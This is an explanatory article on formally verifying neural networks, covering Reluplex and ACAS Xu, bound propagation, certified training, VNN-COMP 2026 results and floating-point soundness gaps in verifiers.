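A ReLU is active when it passes its input on and inactive when it outputs zero. Once the state of all 300 ReLUs is fixed, the network is a linear function and simplex alone can answer the question. But there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and checking a billion per second would take more than 10⁷³ years. Reluplex avoids checking each one by discarding huge groups of combinations at once. For property 3 it needed 52,080 splits over 42 networks, an average of 1,240 per network.

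No known method achieves this for every network, because the problem is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but finding one is at least as hard as any other problem whose solutions are easy to check.

Katz and colleagues show the second part by turning a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", and the task is to choose true (1) or false (0) for each variable so that every clause holds. One ReLU can evaluate this clause:

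c = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − (1 − x₃))

If at least one of the three parts is true, the ReLU outputs 0 and c is 1. Otherwise c is 0. The network adds up the values for all n clauses, and the verifier must determine whether the sum can reach n. The inputs must also be exactly 0 or 1, which the condition x − 2·ReLU(x − 1/2) = 0 ensures for any x between 0 and 1. (The paper's expression for this step meets its condition for every x in that range, so it excludes nothing, but the result holds with the condition given here.) A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle, and no known algorithm is.

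This is a worst-case result, and many individual problems are much easier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four of the competing tools solved all 100 networks built from 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables.

### The mixed-integer encoding

Reluplex is a satisfiability solver, a program that combines a search over either-or choices with a specialised method for the arithmetic. The other exact approach hands the problem to a general-purpose optimiser that accepts linear constraints and variables restricted to whole numbers. Each ReLU gets a switch a, which must be 0 or 1:

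f ≥ 0

f ≥ b

f ≤ b + M(1 − a)

f ≤ M·a

M is a constant larger than any value b can take, positive or negative. With a = 1, the second and third lines force f to equal b. With a = 0, the first and last force f to be 0. (Katz and colleagues use an equivalent version with two switches per ReLU.)

The optimiser begins by letting the switch a take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear problem. It splits the problem into the cases a = 0 and a = 1 only if it has to. A large M makes the constraints too loose while a is still fractional. If M is 1,000 and a is 0.01, they allow f = 10 even when b is −1 and the ReLU would output 0. Tight limits on b allow a smaller M, which makes the encoding much more useful.

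In 2017, Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex and the commercial optimiser Gurobi on eight simple queries about two of the networks. Gurobi solved three within a second each and none of the other five within four hours. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds for each. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, still uses the mixed-integer encoding for smaller networks, with limits that it obtains from bound propagation.

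### From days to seconds

Reluplex settled most of the ten properties, but slowly. The proof of property 6, which requires "clear of conflict" for a distant intruder, took 50 hours for one network. Reluplex did not settle property 7, nor did it settle property 1 on four of the 45 networks.

Katz and colleagues found counterexamples to two of the properties. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" is never the worst option when the intruder is far away and much slower. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but they concluded that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory. The specification was therefore at fault. The counterexample to property 8 revealed a real disagreement between the network and the lookup table, which simulations had also shown, and the remedy was to retrain the network.

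The annual competition still uses these networks. In 2026 it posed 186 problems and allowed 116 seconds for each. Properties 1 to 4 applied to all 45 networks, and the other six to one network each. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools solved all 186 problems, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47. The table compares Reluplex with one of the three, PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List. The competition's results identify the problems only by number, so the table pairs the results by problem order. The verdicts are consistent with this pairing.

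| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | PyRAT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 networks proved in 2.7 hours each on average, 4 unsettled | 45 networks proved in at most 2.8 seconds each |
| 3 | 42 networks proved in 11 minutes each on average | the same 42 proved in at most 3.3 seconds each |
| 6 | proved in 50 hours | proved in 10.3 seconds |
| 7 | unsettled | counterexample in 1.8 seconds |
| 8 | counterexample in 11 hours | counterexample in 1.4 seconds |

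Property 7 is false, then: somewhere in its input range, the network advises a strong turn although the aircraft have 100 seconds left.

Part of the speed-up comes from hardware. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) reports that all teams used ordinary processors in 2020, while the top three in 2022 used graphics processors. Those three combined fast bounding methods with branch and bound, which the next section explains.

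### The table as a complete specification

Ten properties cover a small part of what the networks should do. The table that the networks replace is a much stricter specification, because it gives the right advisory for every point on its grid.

Christensen and colleagues use this in a design called a Safety Net. They run a network on every grid point, compare its advisory with the table's and store the points where the two differ. In flight, the system checks the stored exceptions first and uses the network for everything else. With networks that reproduce at least 97 per cent of the table's entries, the network and its exceptions together fit into the memory of current avionics and agree with the table at every grid point.

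The work covers simplified, open-source systems similar to ACAS Xu and its vertical counterpart. The full systems have up to 10,000 times as many states. The guarantee holds only at the grid points, and a real encounter usually falls between them. An earlier version of the design covered whole regions, but only for fixed speeds and aircraft at the same altitude. Agreement with the table makes the aircraft safe only if the table's advice is safe.

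### Collisions in the closed loop

Each property so far concerns one calculation by one network. Whether two aircraft collide depends on a sequence of calculations, because each turn changes the inputs for the next advisory one second later.

Property 3 shows that a true property may imply little about collisions. Under its conditions, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves an aircraft sideways by about 20 feet. A near mid-air collision means a horizontal distance of less than 500 feet with no vertical separation, and by this point no advisory can keep the aircraft 500 feet apart.

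Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the closed loop never reaches such a near collision. They assumed favourable conditions: the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every advisory immediately and exactly, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies in a straight line.

The analysis works backwards from collisions. It starts with all situations in which the aircraft have just come within 500 feet of each other and the last advisory was, for example, weak left. The equations of motion give the exact set of positions one second earlier. Running the networks on these positions shows where the advisory would have been weak left, and the other positions are discarded. The calculation then goes back another second. If no positions are left, that collision cannot happen. If the calculation reaches positions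 where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, too far for the system to be active, the steps describe a complete flight into a collision.

To keep the number of network runs finite, Bak and Tran rounded positions to steps of 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees. Rounding changes the system, so they replayed the collisions they found in the rounded system with the original networks, and the aircraft still collided. Finding such a case usually took less than a minute.

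In one case, the aircraft is slow and the intruder fast, and the system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but too late to prevent a collision. In a second, more worrying case, the aircraft is already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it, and the system turns it back into that path, causing a collision that would not otherwise have happened. In a third case, the advisory flips from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle θ jumps from −π to π. Both values describe the same direction, straight behind, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

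The analysis covers only the networks, so it does not show how many of these failures also occur with the original table. For example, the slow turn in the first case may not be a compression error, since Bak and Tran suggest that the system would need a longer range.

A proof exists for a restricted system. If the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and the system rounds its inputs to a finer grid before running the networks, no near collision is possible at the one-second intervals checked. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. It does not extend to the original networks without rounding, and those networks produced a collision at 964 feet per second.

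Random simulation finds some of these failures but misses the extreme ones. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million random encounters in which the two aircraft stayed at the same altitude, and about one in 88,000 ended in a near collision. The fastest aircraft in these near collisions flew at 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, there were on average 0.07 collisions per 1.5 million simulations, so a test campaign of that size would usually have found none.

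Assuming perfect sensing strengthens the negative result, because the aircraft collide even when every input is correct, but it also means that the 32-minute proof no longer applies once a reported distance or angle is wrong. Bak and Tran describe an earlier analysis of a simplified system that could allow for sensor errors, inexact turns and pilot delay. It needed 227 processor-hours even with both speeds fixed, and it still required a stated limit on the sensor errors. If a camera and a perception network supplied the five inputs, that limit would be an unproved premise, like the 3 m bound in the braking example.

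## Small-image classifiers: proofs that hold for every small change of the pixels

Image classifiers lack the physical inputs that made the ACAS Xu properties easy to write, so researchers use a weaker specification that doesn't require defining a cat or a stop sign. The network must give the same answer for a particular photograph however its pixels change, as long as each pixel changes by only a small amount.

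Verifiers can now prove this property for classifiers with millions of parameters, mostly on pictures of 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels.

### Adversarial examples

Researchers chose this specification because classifiers often violate it. They have known since 2013 that a change too small for a person to notice can change a network's answer. An image altered this way is called an adversarial example. Brix and colleagues point out that such changes can come from an attacker or arise by chance.

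Changes too small to see can add up to a large change in a classifier's score. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 values, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. Suppose the values run from 0 to 1 and a class score is a weighted sum of them, with weights of about 0.1 in size, some positive and some negative. Raising every value that has a positive weight by 0.008 and lowering the others by the same amount moves each value by only two of the 255 steps of brightness that a screen can show. But the score rises by 3,072 × 0.1 × 0.008, or about 2.5, because every change raises it. Deep networks often behave roughly like weighted sums when the changes to their input are small.

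The standard attack, projected gradient descent, changes the image in small steps, as feature visualisation does, but to make a wrong class score higher than the right one. After each step it moves any value that has gone beyond the permitted change back to the limit, and it usually runs from many random starting points. If it finds an image that the network misclassifies, anyone can confirm the error by running the network on that image, but a failed search doesn't prove that no such image exists, however long it ran.

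### Local robustness in the maximum norm

Let x be the original image, t its class, and N(x)ⱼ the score that the network gives to class j. The network is locally robust at x if

N(x′)ₜ > N(x′)ⱼ for every other class j and every image x′ with maxᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε

The expression maxᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| is the largest difference between the two images in any single pixel value, which is their distance in the maximum norm. Each value may change by at most ε, so the permitted images form a box around x.

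CIFAR-10, the usual test collection, has pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. With ε = 2/255, each of a picture's 3,072 values can stay the same or move one or two steps up or down, so the box around a single picture contains 5³⁰⁷², or about 10²¹⁴⁷, different images.

To prove robustness, a verifier shows that the margin N(x′)ₜ − N(x′)ⱼ stays positive throughout the box for each wrong class j. This means bounding a number, as in the earlier proof that y ≤ 4.5. The exact encodings from the ACAS Xu work also apply here, but image classifiers have far more than 300 ReLUs, so verifiers start with bounds that are quick to compute but may be too loose.

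### Interval bounds and linear bounds

A function of one input is enough to compare the methods:

y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between −1 and 1

For negative x, y is 0. It then rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Its true maximum is 0.5, so the specification y ≤ 0.6 holds.

Interval bounds are the layer-by-layer limits that were too loose for the earlier toy network. Here ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5, so the largest y that these ranges allow is 1 − 2·0 = 1. This is again too high, because the ranges leave out the fact that both ReLUs depend on the same x.

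Linear bounds do record it. If the input a of a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

αa ≤ ReLU(a) ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α is adjustable. In the example, the first ReLU is at most (x + 1)/2 and the second is at least α(x − 0.5). The second enters y with a minus sign, so its lower bound helps to limit y from above:

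y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2α(x − 0.5) = (0.5 − 2α)x + 0.5 + α

With α = 0, the right-hand side can reach 1, which is no better than the interval bound. With α = 1, it can reach 3. The best choice is α = 0.25, which cancels x and gives a bound of 0.75.

CROWN, a method from 2018, sets each slope by a fixed rule, which gives α = 0 here because most of the second ReLU's input range is negative. Its successor, α-CROWN, starts from such a choice and improves the slopes step by step, much as training improves weights. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a correct bound, so a program that stops before finding the best slopes gives a looser bound that is still correct.

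In a deep network, the method works back from the output, replacing one layer after another with lines, until a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant bounds the margin. The lowest value of this sum over the box is its value at the original image minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, the same arithmetic as in the adversarial example above. Nearly all the computation is multiplication of large matrices, which graphics processors do quickly.

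### Branch and bound

The best linear bound in the example is 0.75, which is too loose to prove y ≤ 0.6. Branch and bound divides the problem into cases that are easier to bound. Here one split, at x = 0, is enough to prove y ≤ 0.6.

If x is at most 0, both ReLUs output 0, and so y is 0. If x is at least 0, the first ReLU simply outputs x, and no upper line is necessary. The bound becomes

y ≤ x − 2α(x − 0.5) = (1 − 2α)x + α

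With α = 0.5, this equals 0.5. Both cases now satisfy y ≤ 0.6, which proves the specification. Intervals would still give an upper bound of 1 in the second case, so the proof needs both the split and the adjustable slope.

Real verifiers keep a list of open cases. They bound each one, discard those that meet the specification, and split the rest again, while an attack searches for a counterexample. If the network has only a few inputs, they can split the input ranges, as in the example. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and halving the range of each one once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes, so verifiers split on the ReLUs instead. In one case the chosen ReLU's input z is at least 0, and in the other it is at most 0.

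β-CROWN builds the condition "z is at least 0" into the bound, because deep inside a network that condition does not correspond to a simple range of pixel values. Where z ≥ 0, adding βz to an upper bound on y keeps the bound correct for any β ≥ 0. The program adjusts β and the slopes together to make the bound as low as possible.

Results from the 2026 verification competition suggest how much splitting helps. One entrant, SuperSimple, is a deliberately basic tool that runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and never splits. Ladner and colleagues report that it proved none of the 200 problems on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, while the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 127. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the proposers had already removed the problems that plain CROWN could prove. On a set of malware classifiers, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and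 α,β-CROWN proved 121.

### Training a network so that the proofs succeed

Even good bounds are often too loose to prove much about a network trained in the usual way. Certified training therefore includes the bounds in the training.

Ordinary training lowers a loss, a number that is small when the right class has a much higher score than the others. The simplest form of certified training computes interval bounds on the scores over the box around each training image. It then calculates the loss for the worst case these bounds allow, using the lower bound for the right class and the upper bounds for the others. Lowering this loss pushes the network towards answers that are stable and that interval bounds can prove stable.

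The method has a side effect that costs accuracy. In the example above, intervals gave 1 although y never exceeds 0.5. Training on that bound would change the weights to remove a danger that does not exist, and in a classifier such changes can remove useful distinctions. A method called MTL-IBP softens this by mixing two losses:

(1 − w) × (loss on an adversarial example) + w × (loss from the interval bounds)

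A small w gives a more accurate network that is harder to verify.

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six networks in this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Kaulen proposed the harder cases as a benchmark, and Ladner and colleagues report the results. Standard accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly. TinyImageNet has 200 classes and slightly larger pictures than CIFAR-10.

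| Images and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

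Classifiers trained without regard to proofs have exceeded 95 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 for years. Making the network provable for pixel changes of up to 2/255 lowers accuracy by more than ten percentage points, and raising the limit to 8/255 lowers it by another 26. A change of 8/255 is only about 3 per cent of the brightness range. At that setting, the smaller network misclassifies more than four in ten unaltered test images.

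In all, 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks timed out, using almost 35 days of computing time without reaching a verdict. The timeouts also make it hard to compare networks. At 2/255 the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but if every unfinished task had ended in a proof, its figure would be 74.61 per cent against 72.62 for the smaller one. These results therefore do not show which of the two is more robust.

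### The 2026 competition

Thirteen tools entered the main track, which had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems. The organisers ran each tool on rented machines of similar cost. Tools earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. On each benchmark, the tool with the most points received a score of 100, and the others received proportional scores.

α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 of 2,400 possible points and settled 3,164 problems. It combines the methods described above with "cutting planes", extra constraints that exclude combinations of ReLU states the linear bounds would otherwise allow.

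Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6 points and 3,108 settled problems, ahead of PyRAT with 1,813.6, and received no penalties in the main track. It combines published techniques with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that its developers describe as "maybe new". Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University, the latter of whom also worked on the ACAS Xu collisions, had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, write it in two months, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. α,β-CROWN, by comparison, grew out of a series of research papers that began with CROWN in 2018. A lack of expertise in writing such software is evidently no longer much of an obstacle, at least for people who know the field as well as Bak does.

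The table gives the results for eight sets of image problems. "Settled" means proved or refuted within the time limit.

| Benchmark | Problems | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples by α,β-CROWN | Settled by Vibecheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 158 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 139 | 38 | 178 |
| Certified training | 60 | 27 | 11 | 33 |
| VGG-16 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 16 |
| Vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 111 |
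| Object detector | 72 | 66 | 0 | 64 |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 0 | 36 | 22 |
| Camera motion | 100 | 93 | 6 | 99 |

These numbers are not certified accuracies, because the proposers of several benchmarks removed problems that were too easy, and some also removed most problems where an attack had found a counterexample. The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed four of the eight benchmarks, and Bak proposed the VGG-16 benchmark.

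Teams may also adjust their tools to the benchmarks. Brix and colleagues warn that the best tools contain many methods and settings, and that performance depends heavily on which ones are chosen. An engineer with a new network and no expert help will probably get worse results than those in the table.

### What the proposers simplified

VGG-16, a classifier for full-size ImageNet photographs, has 138 million parameters and was the largest network in the main track. Its 18 problems range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN proved 15 of them in 9 to 26 seconds each and took about 18 minutes for each of the other three. Vibecheck also proved one of those three, and no other tool proved any of them.

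Proofs about a network of this size are possible because the difficulty depends less on the number of parameters than on the number of undecided ReLUs, those whose input can be either positive or negative within the box. All other ReLUs are linear within the box and need no approximation. Changing one pixel leaves most of the ReLUs in a large network decided, so the verifier has few ReLUs to split. The Relusplitter benchmark confirms that undecided ReLUs matter, since its software rewrites a network to compute exactly the same function with more of them, and this makes the network harder to verify.

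For vision transformers, the proposers shrank the networks. The two in the competition have two or three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, whereas a standard one has about 86 million. They classify about 60 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The proposers also replaced layer normalisation, a standard step in transformers, with batch normalisation. Layer normalisation rescales each image's activations by their own spread, which changes with the input and is hard to bound, while batch normalisation uses constants fixed after training and is therefore linear. With ε = 1/255 and 100 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN still left 77 of the 200 unsettled. (A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200, most within about a second. This benchmark contains almost no false properties, however, so it would not expose a tool that declares everything proved, a problem that the next section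 takes up.)

The object detector is a version of YOLOv2, a network that draws boxes around objects and names them. This version replaces the main part with a much smaller network and reduces the input to 52 by 52 pixels. The specification requires only that at least one box still reports the same object with sufficient confidence, so a detector that also reported a pedestrian on an empty stretch of road would satisfy it.

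Verifiers had the least success with the traffic sign networks, although these networks' task is the closest to driving. No tool proved any property, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 problems, usually within seconds. The best of the networks recognises 96.45 per cent of German test signs. To run on cheap hardware, they restrict most weights to −1 or 1 and reduce many intermediate results to −1 or 1, depending on whether they are negative or positive. If a verifier cannot determine which it is, its bounds must cover everything from −1 to 1, which makes them very loose.

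For ordinary ImageNet classifiers and changes to the whole picture, researchers mostly rely on guarantees from random sampling, the subject of a later section.

### What a robustness proof leaves out

Local robustness can supply a small part of the premise that the braking proof needed. Suppose the network estimates a distance of 41 m from a photograph taken 40 m from an obstacle, and a verifier proves that changing each pixel by up to 2/255 moves the estimate by at most 2 m. The error is then at most 3 m for every image within that range of changes.

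A car's camera will almost never record an image from the box on the road. If the sun comes out and every pixel value rises by a tenth of the brightness range, the change is about 25 steps, more than three times what ε = 8/255 allows. If the camera turns enough to shift the picture by one pixel, values along the edge of a dark car against a bright sky can change by 200 steps. Fog, glare on the lens or a cyclist who was not in the original photograph also put the image far outside the box. A small bound in the maximum norm covers faint noise, and possibly the changes made by an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed.

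Enlarging the box does not solve this. When ε reaches half the brightness range, every box contains the same uniformly grey picture. No network can then be robust for both a cat photograph and a dog photograph, because it would have to classify the grey picture as both. Even at much smaller ε, the box contains many images that no camera produces, as with the over-approximated camera model described earlier.

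A proof of stability can certify a wrong answer. A network that outputs "cat" for every input is locally robust everywhere, for any ε. Certified accuracy guards against this by counting only images that the network classifies correctly, but this requires labels, which are not available when the network is in use. If the network then mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign, the verifier may prove that it makes the same mistake on every nearby image.

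For images outside the test set, certified accuracy is only a statistical estimate. With 10,000 test images, a figure of 66 per cent has a sampling error of about one percentage point, provided that the new images come from the same source as the test images. To find out which new images are among the 66 per cent, one has to run the verifier on each of them, and the 1,000-second limit in Kaulen's experiment is far too long for a moving car.

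### Rotation, camera motion and keypoints

Some researchers replace the box with a description of the movement. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) observe that a slight change of camera angle can alter every pixel, so a box large enough to contain the result would be useless, even though the change depends on a single number, the angle. They describe a geometric transformation in three steps. The first maps each pixel of the new image back to a position in the old one. The second mixes the neighbouring pixel values, because that position usually falls between pixels. The third adjusts brightness and contrast by replacing each value p with ψp + φ.

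A bright stripe one pixel wide shows the advantage. Let three neighbouring pixels have the values (0, 1, 0), and shift the picture to the right by a distance t between 0 and 1 pixel. The values become

(0, 1 − t, t)

If a verifier tracks only the range of each pixel, the second and third pixels can each take any value from 0 to 1. The box then includes (0, 0, 0), where the stripe has vanished, and (0, 1, 1), where it has doubled in width. No shift produces either picture, but the verifier must account for both. If it instead represents each pixel as a linear expression in t, the two values always add up to 1, which excludes the impossible pictures.

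When an image is rotated, its pixel values are not exactly linear in the angle. DeepG computes one line above and one line below each pixel's true value. It fits these lines to sampled angles, then corrects them until they are guaranteed to hold over the whole range. Semantify-NN instead adds the rotation to the front of the network as extra layers, so that an existing verifier can treat the angle as an input. According to Estornell and colleagues, this second approach often gives loose bounds.

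Both methods transform the whole picture at once, but in a real scene one object may turn while another moves sideways. Estornell and colleagues therefore divide the picture into objects, bound each one under its own transformation, and recombine the bounds. In a robot arm with two links, for example, the first link rotates by an angle θ₁, and the second rotates by θ₂ and also moves with the end of the first. If θ₁ lies between 45 and 50 degrees and θ₂ between 10 and 13 degrees, those ranges determine bounds on every pixel, which the verifier then passes through the network and the equations of motion. The researchers tested this on simulations of the two-link arm, a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart. They know exactly which pixels belong to which object in these simple, computer-drawn pictures, but nobody has that knowledge for pictures of a real street.

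A network can also learn the transformation from examples. In one competition benchmark, a generative network slants handwritten digits, and the verifier has to prove that a classifier labels every slanted version correctly. α,β-CROWN settled all 72 problems, proving 64 and finding counterexamples for the other 8. Such a proof covers the images that the generative network produces, and Estornell and colleagues caution that it is hard to know how accurately a learned transformation matches the real one.

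The camera-motion benchmark uses detailed three-dimensional scans of rooms to compute the images that a camera would record from slightly different positions and angles. The task is to classify objects into 20 categories from pictures of 32 by 56 pixels. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the 100 problems and proved 93. The movements are tiny, however. Ladner and colleagues give 0.00001 m and 0.00025 degrees as examples. A car at 20 m/s covers 0.00001 m, a hundredth of a millimetre, in half a millionth of a second, and it travels 67 cm between two frames of a video with 30 frames per second.

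To fit the competition's format, the proposers reduced each movement to a lowest and highest value for each pixel. This loose description allowed the stripe to vanish, and it is probably one reason the movements had to be so small.

Keypoint detection is closer to measurement than classification is, because the network outputs positions instead of a class. For example, it can mark the nose, tail and wing tips of a parked aircraft, and other software can then use those points to work out the aircraft's orientation. The network produces a grid of scores, called a heatmap, for each keypoint, and the highest score marks the keypoint's position.

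Earlier proofs limited the error of each keypoint separately. *From Decoupled to Coupled*, by Luo and Liu (2026), argues that this is stricter than necessary. Suppose the software tolerates a change of up to 2 pixels in the relative position of two keypoints. To guarantee this with separate limits, each keypoint may move by at most 1 pixel. If both move 3 pixels in the same direction, they fail the test although their relative position is unchanged. Luo and Liu instead write the permitted errors of all keypoints as one set of linear inequalities. They compute a set that contains every heatmap the network can produce, then use a mixed-integer optimiser to look for a heatmap in that set whose highest scores lie in forbidden positions. If there is none, the property is proved. Otherwise the result is "unknown", because the set also contains heatmaps that the network never produces.

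The encoding uses a yes-or-no variable for each keypoint at each grid position. Ten keypoints on heatmaps of 64 by 64 positions would require 40,960 variables before any simplification. In their experiments, Luo and Liu proved a high proportion of cases, including under strict error limits at which the separate method failed.

Luo and Liu's proofs cover every weighted average of a photograph and several altered versions of it. With n altered versions, the verifier handles only n + 1 weights, however many pixels the images have. But averaging a photograph with a version in which a wing tip is hidden produces a half-transparent obstruction, and the proofs don't cover an obstruction in a different place unless one of the altered versions includes it.

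## Verified networks on real hardware: when the proof and the running program differ

The verifiers described so far treat a network as a function of real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. A computer rounds the result of almost every step, so the program running in a car computes a slightly different function from the one in the proof.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Most networks run in single precision, a format that stores each number in 32 bits and keeps about seven significant decimal digits. Near 100,000,000, the numbers it can represent are 8 apart, so adding 1 changes nothing. The order of operations then decides the result:

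(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Each unit of a network adds up many products, often thousands. A graphics processor splits such a sum into parts, and the grouping, which affects rounding, can depend on the chip, the software library and even the number of images processed at once. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares the outputs of 87,840 models across hardware from several manufacturers. The outputs differed from the baseline for 0.2 per cent of models on AMD hardware and 14.1 per cent on a Mac, though faulty software, not rounding, caused some of these differences.

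Rounding can also break a property that clearly holds in exact arithmetic. The function x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of ReLU, should never fall as x rises. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, show that in single precision it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.0000029.

### Proofs with almost no margin

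Errors this small matter only when a proof holds by a tiny margin. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) was the first paper to search for such cases systematically. It tested MIPVerify, a verifier based on the mixed-integer encoding, on two small classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10. Jia and Rinard darkened test images until MIPVerify could only just prove robustness, then searched the permitted variations of each darkened image for one that the running network misclassified.

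Jia and Rinard tested two classifiers on 32 images each, using five ways of computing the convolutional layers, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 of them, they found a misclassified image that the verifier had ruled out. A fast method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82, but all five methods produced some.

CROWN, which uses looser bounds, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images and for none of the darkened ones. Its looseness accidentally provided a safety margin, but this margin does not protect against an attacker who can choose the network's weights. Jia and Rinard constructed a network for which CROWN's proof was also wrong.

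The darkened images were chosen to be as close to the limit as possible, so the rate of 82 out of 320 is a poor guide to how often ordinary proofs fail. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) makes the same distinction for medical images, where a numerical difference is harmless when the leading class is far ahead and becomes visible only when it changes which class leads. In the braking example, rounding would probably move an ordinary network's distance estimate by less than a centimetre, which hardly matters beside a 3 m limit.

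### Theoretical and practical soundness

When a network comes from an untrusted supplier, it matters which kind of soundness a verifier has. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two kinds. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's exact, real-number output, and practically sound if they contain every output the network can produce on the system where it runs.

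Carefully built verifiers already account for their own rounding. They calculate with intervals, rounding each lower limit down and each upper limit up, so the interval always contains the exact result. The sum above shows why this is not enough. A verifier that subtracts first gets an interval from 1 to 1, which correctly contains the exact sum, 1. But a chip that adds first outputs 0, which is outside the interval. If the verifier had also added first, it would have rounded 100,000,001 down to 100,000,000 and up to 100,000,008, and its final interval, from 0 to 8, would have contained both results.

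Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds always contain the exact output, and that they also contain the running program's output if the verifier performs operations in the same order as the program. They also prove that if the hardware may use any order, a verifier that follows one particular order will miss a possible result for some sums. Simple rules such as adding the largest numbers first do not reliably find the worst order, and the researchers suspect that finding it is NP-hard.

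They then tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, including MIPVerify, DeepPoly and β-CROWN. The test networks were versions of a digit classifier that behave normally on some systems and wrongly on others. On a graphics processor, one of them classified 98.11 per cent of the test images correctly when given ten at a time, but 0.11 per cent when given one at a time.

No configuration was practically sound. All ten missed the faulty behaviour of two networks, one that reacts to the number format and one that reacts to rare orders of addition. All ten handled the easiest network correctly, and four also handled one of medium difficulty, a success that Szász and colleagues attribute to luck. None of the eight systems on which they ran the networks used one of the rare orders, so that failure remains hypothetical. The number-format failure can occur in practice, because both formats are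 in common use.

Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a network by chance. But a carmaker that buys a network with a proof of robustness should ask which chip, library and number format the proof assumes.

### Errors in the verifiers

Verifiers also have ordinary bugs, and a false "proved" is hard to notice when nobody knows the right answer. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests for such bugs with 26 small networks that have 206 planted counterexamples, which the usual attacks do not find. A verifier that reports "proved" for any of these problems has a bug.

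α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both did so on some networks with average pooling, a step that replaces small patches of activations with their mean. Both tools compute bounds with the same library, which assumed that the patches lie exactly side by side and gave wrong bounds when they didn't. The library's developers have fixed the bug. Comparing the two tools with each other might never have exposed it, because they shared the mistake.

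The 2023 version of Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, reported false proofs for at least 90 per cent of the planted problems on vision transformers. In that year's competition, it had reported proofs for an entire set of vision transformer problems, but that result later turned out to be unsound. This is a reason for caution about ACT's 200 vision transformer proofs in 2026.

The competition has since adopted such tests. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a version of SoundnessBench in which every property is false. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) instead uses properties known to be true.

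Ladner and colleagues counted 1,135 incorrect results in the main track of the 2026 competition, including missing counterexamples. Agate, an early prototype, produced 955 of them. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, had 94, α,β-CROWN had one, and five of the thirteen tools had none. These counts are probably too low, because when tools disagree, the organisers reject a proof only if another tool supplies a valid counterexample.

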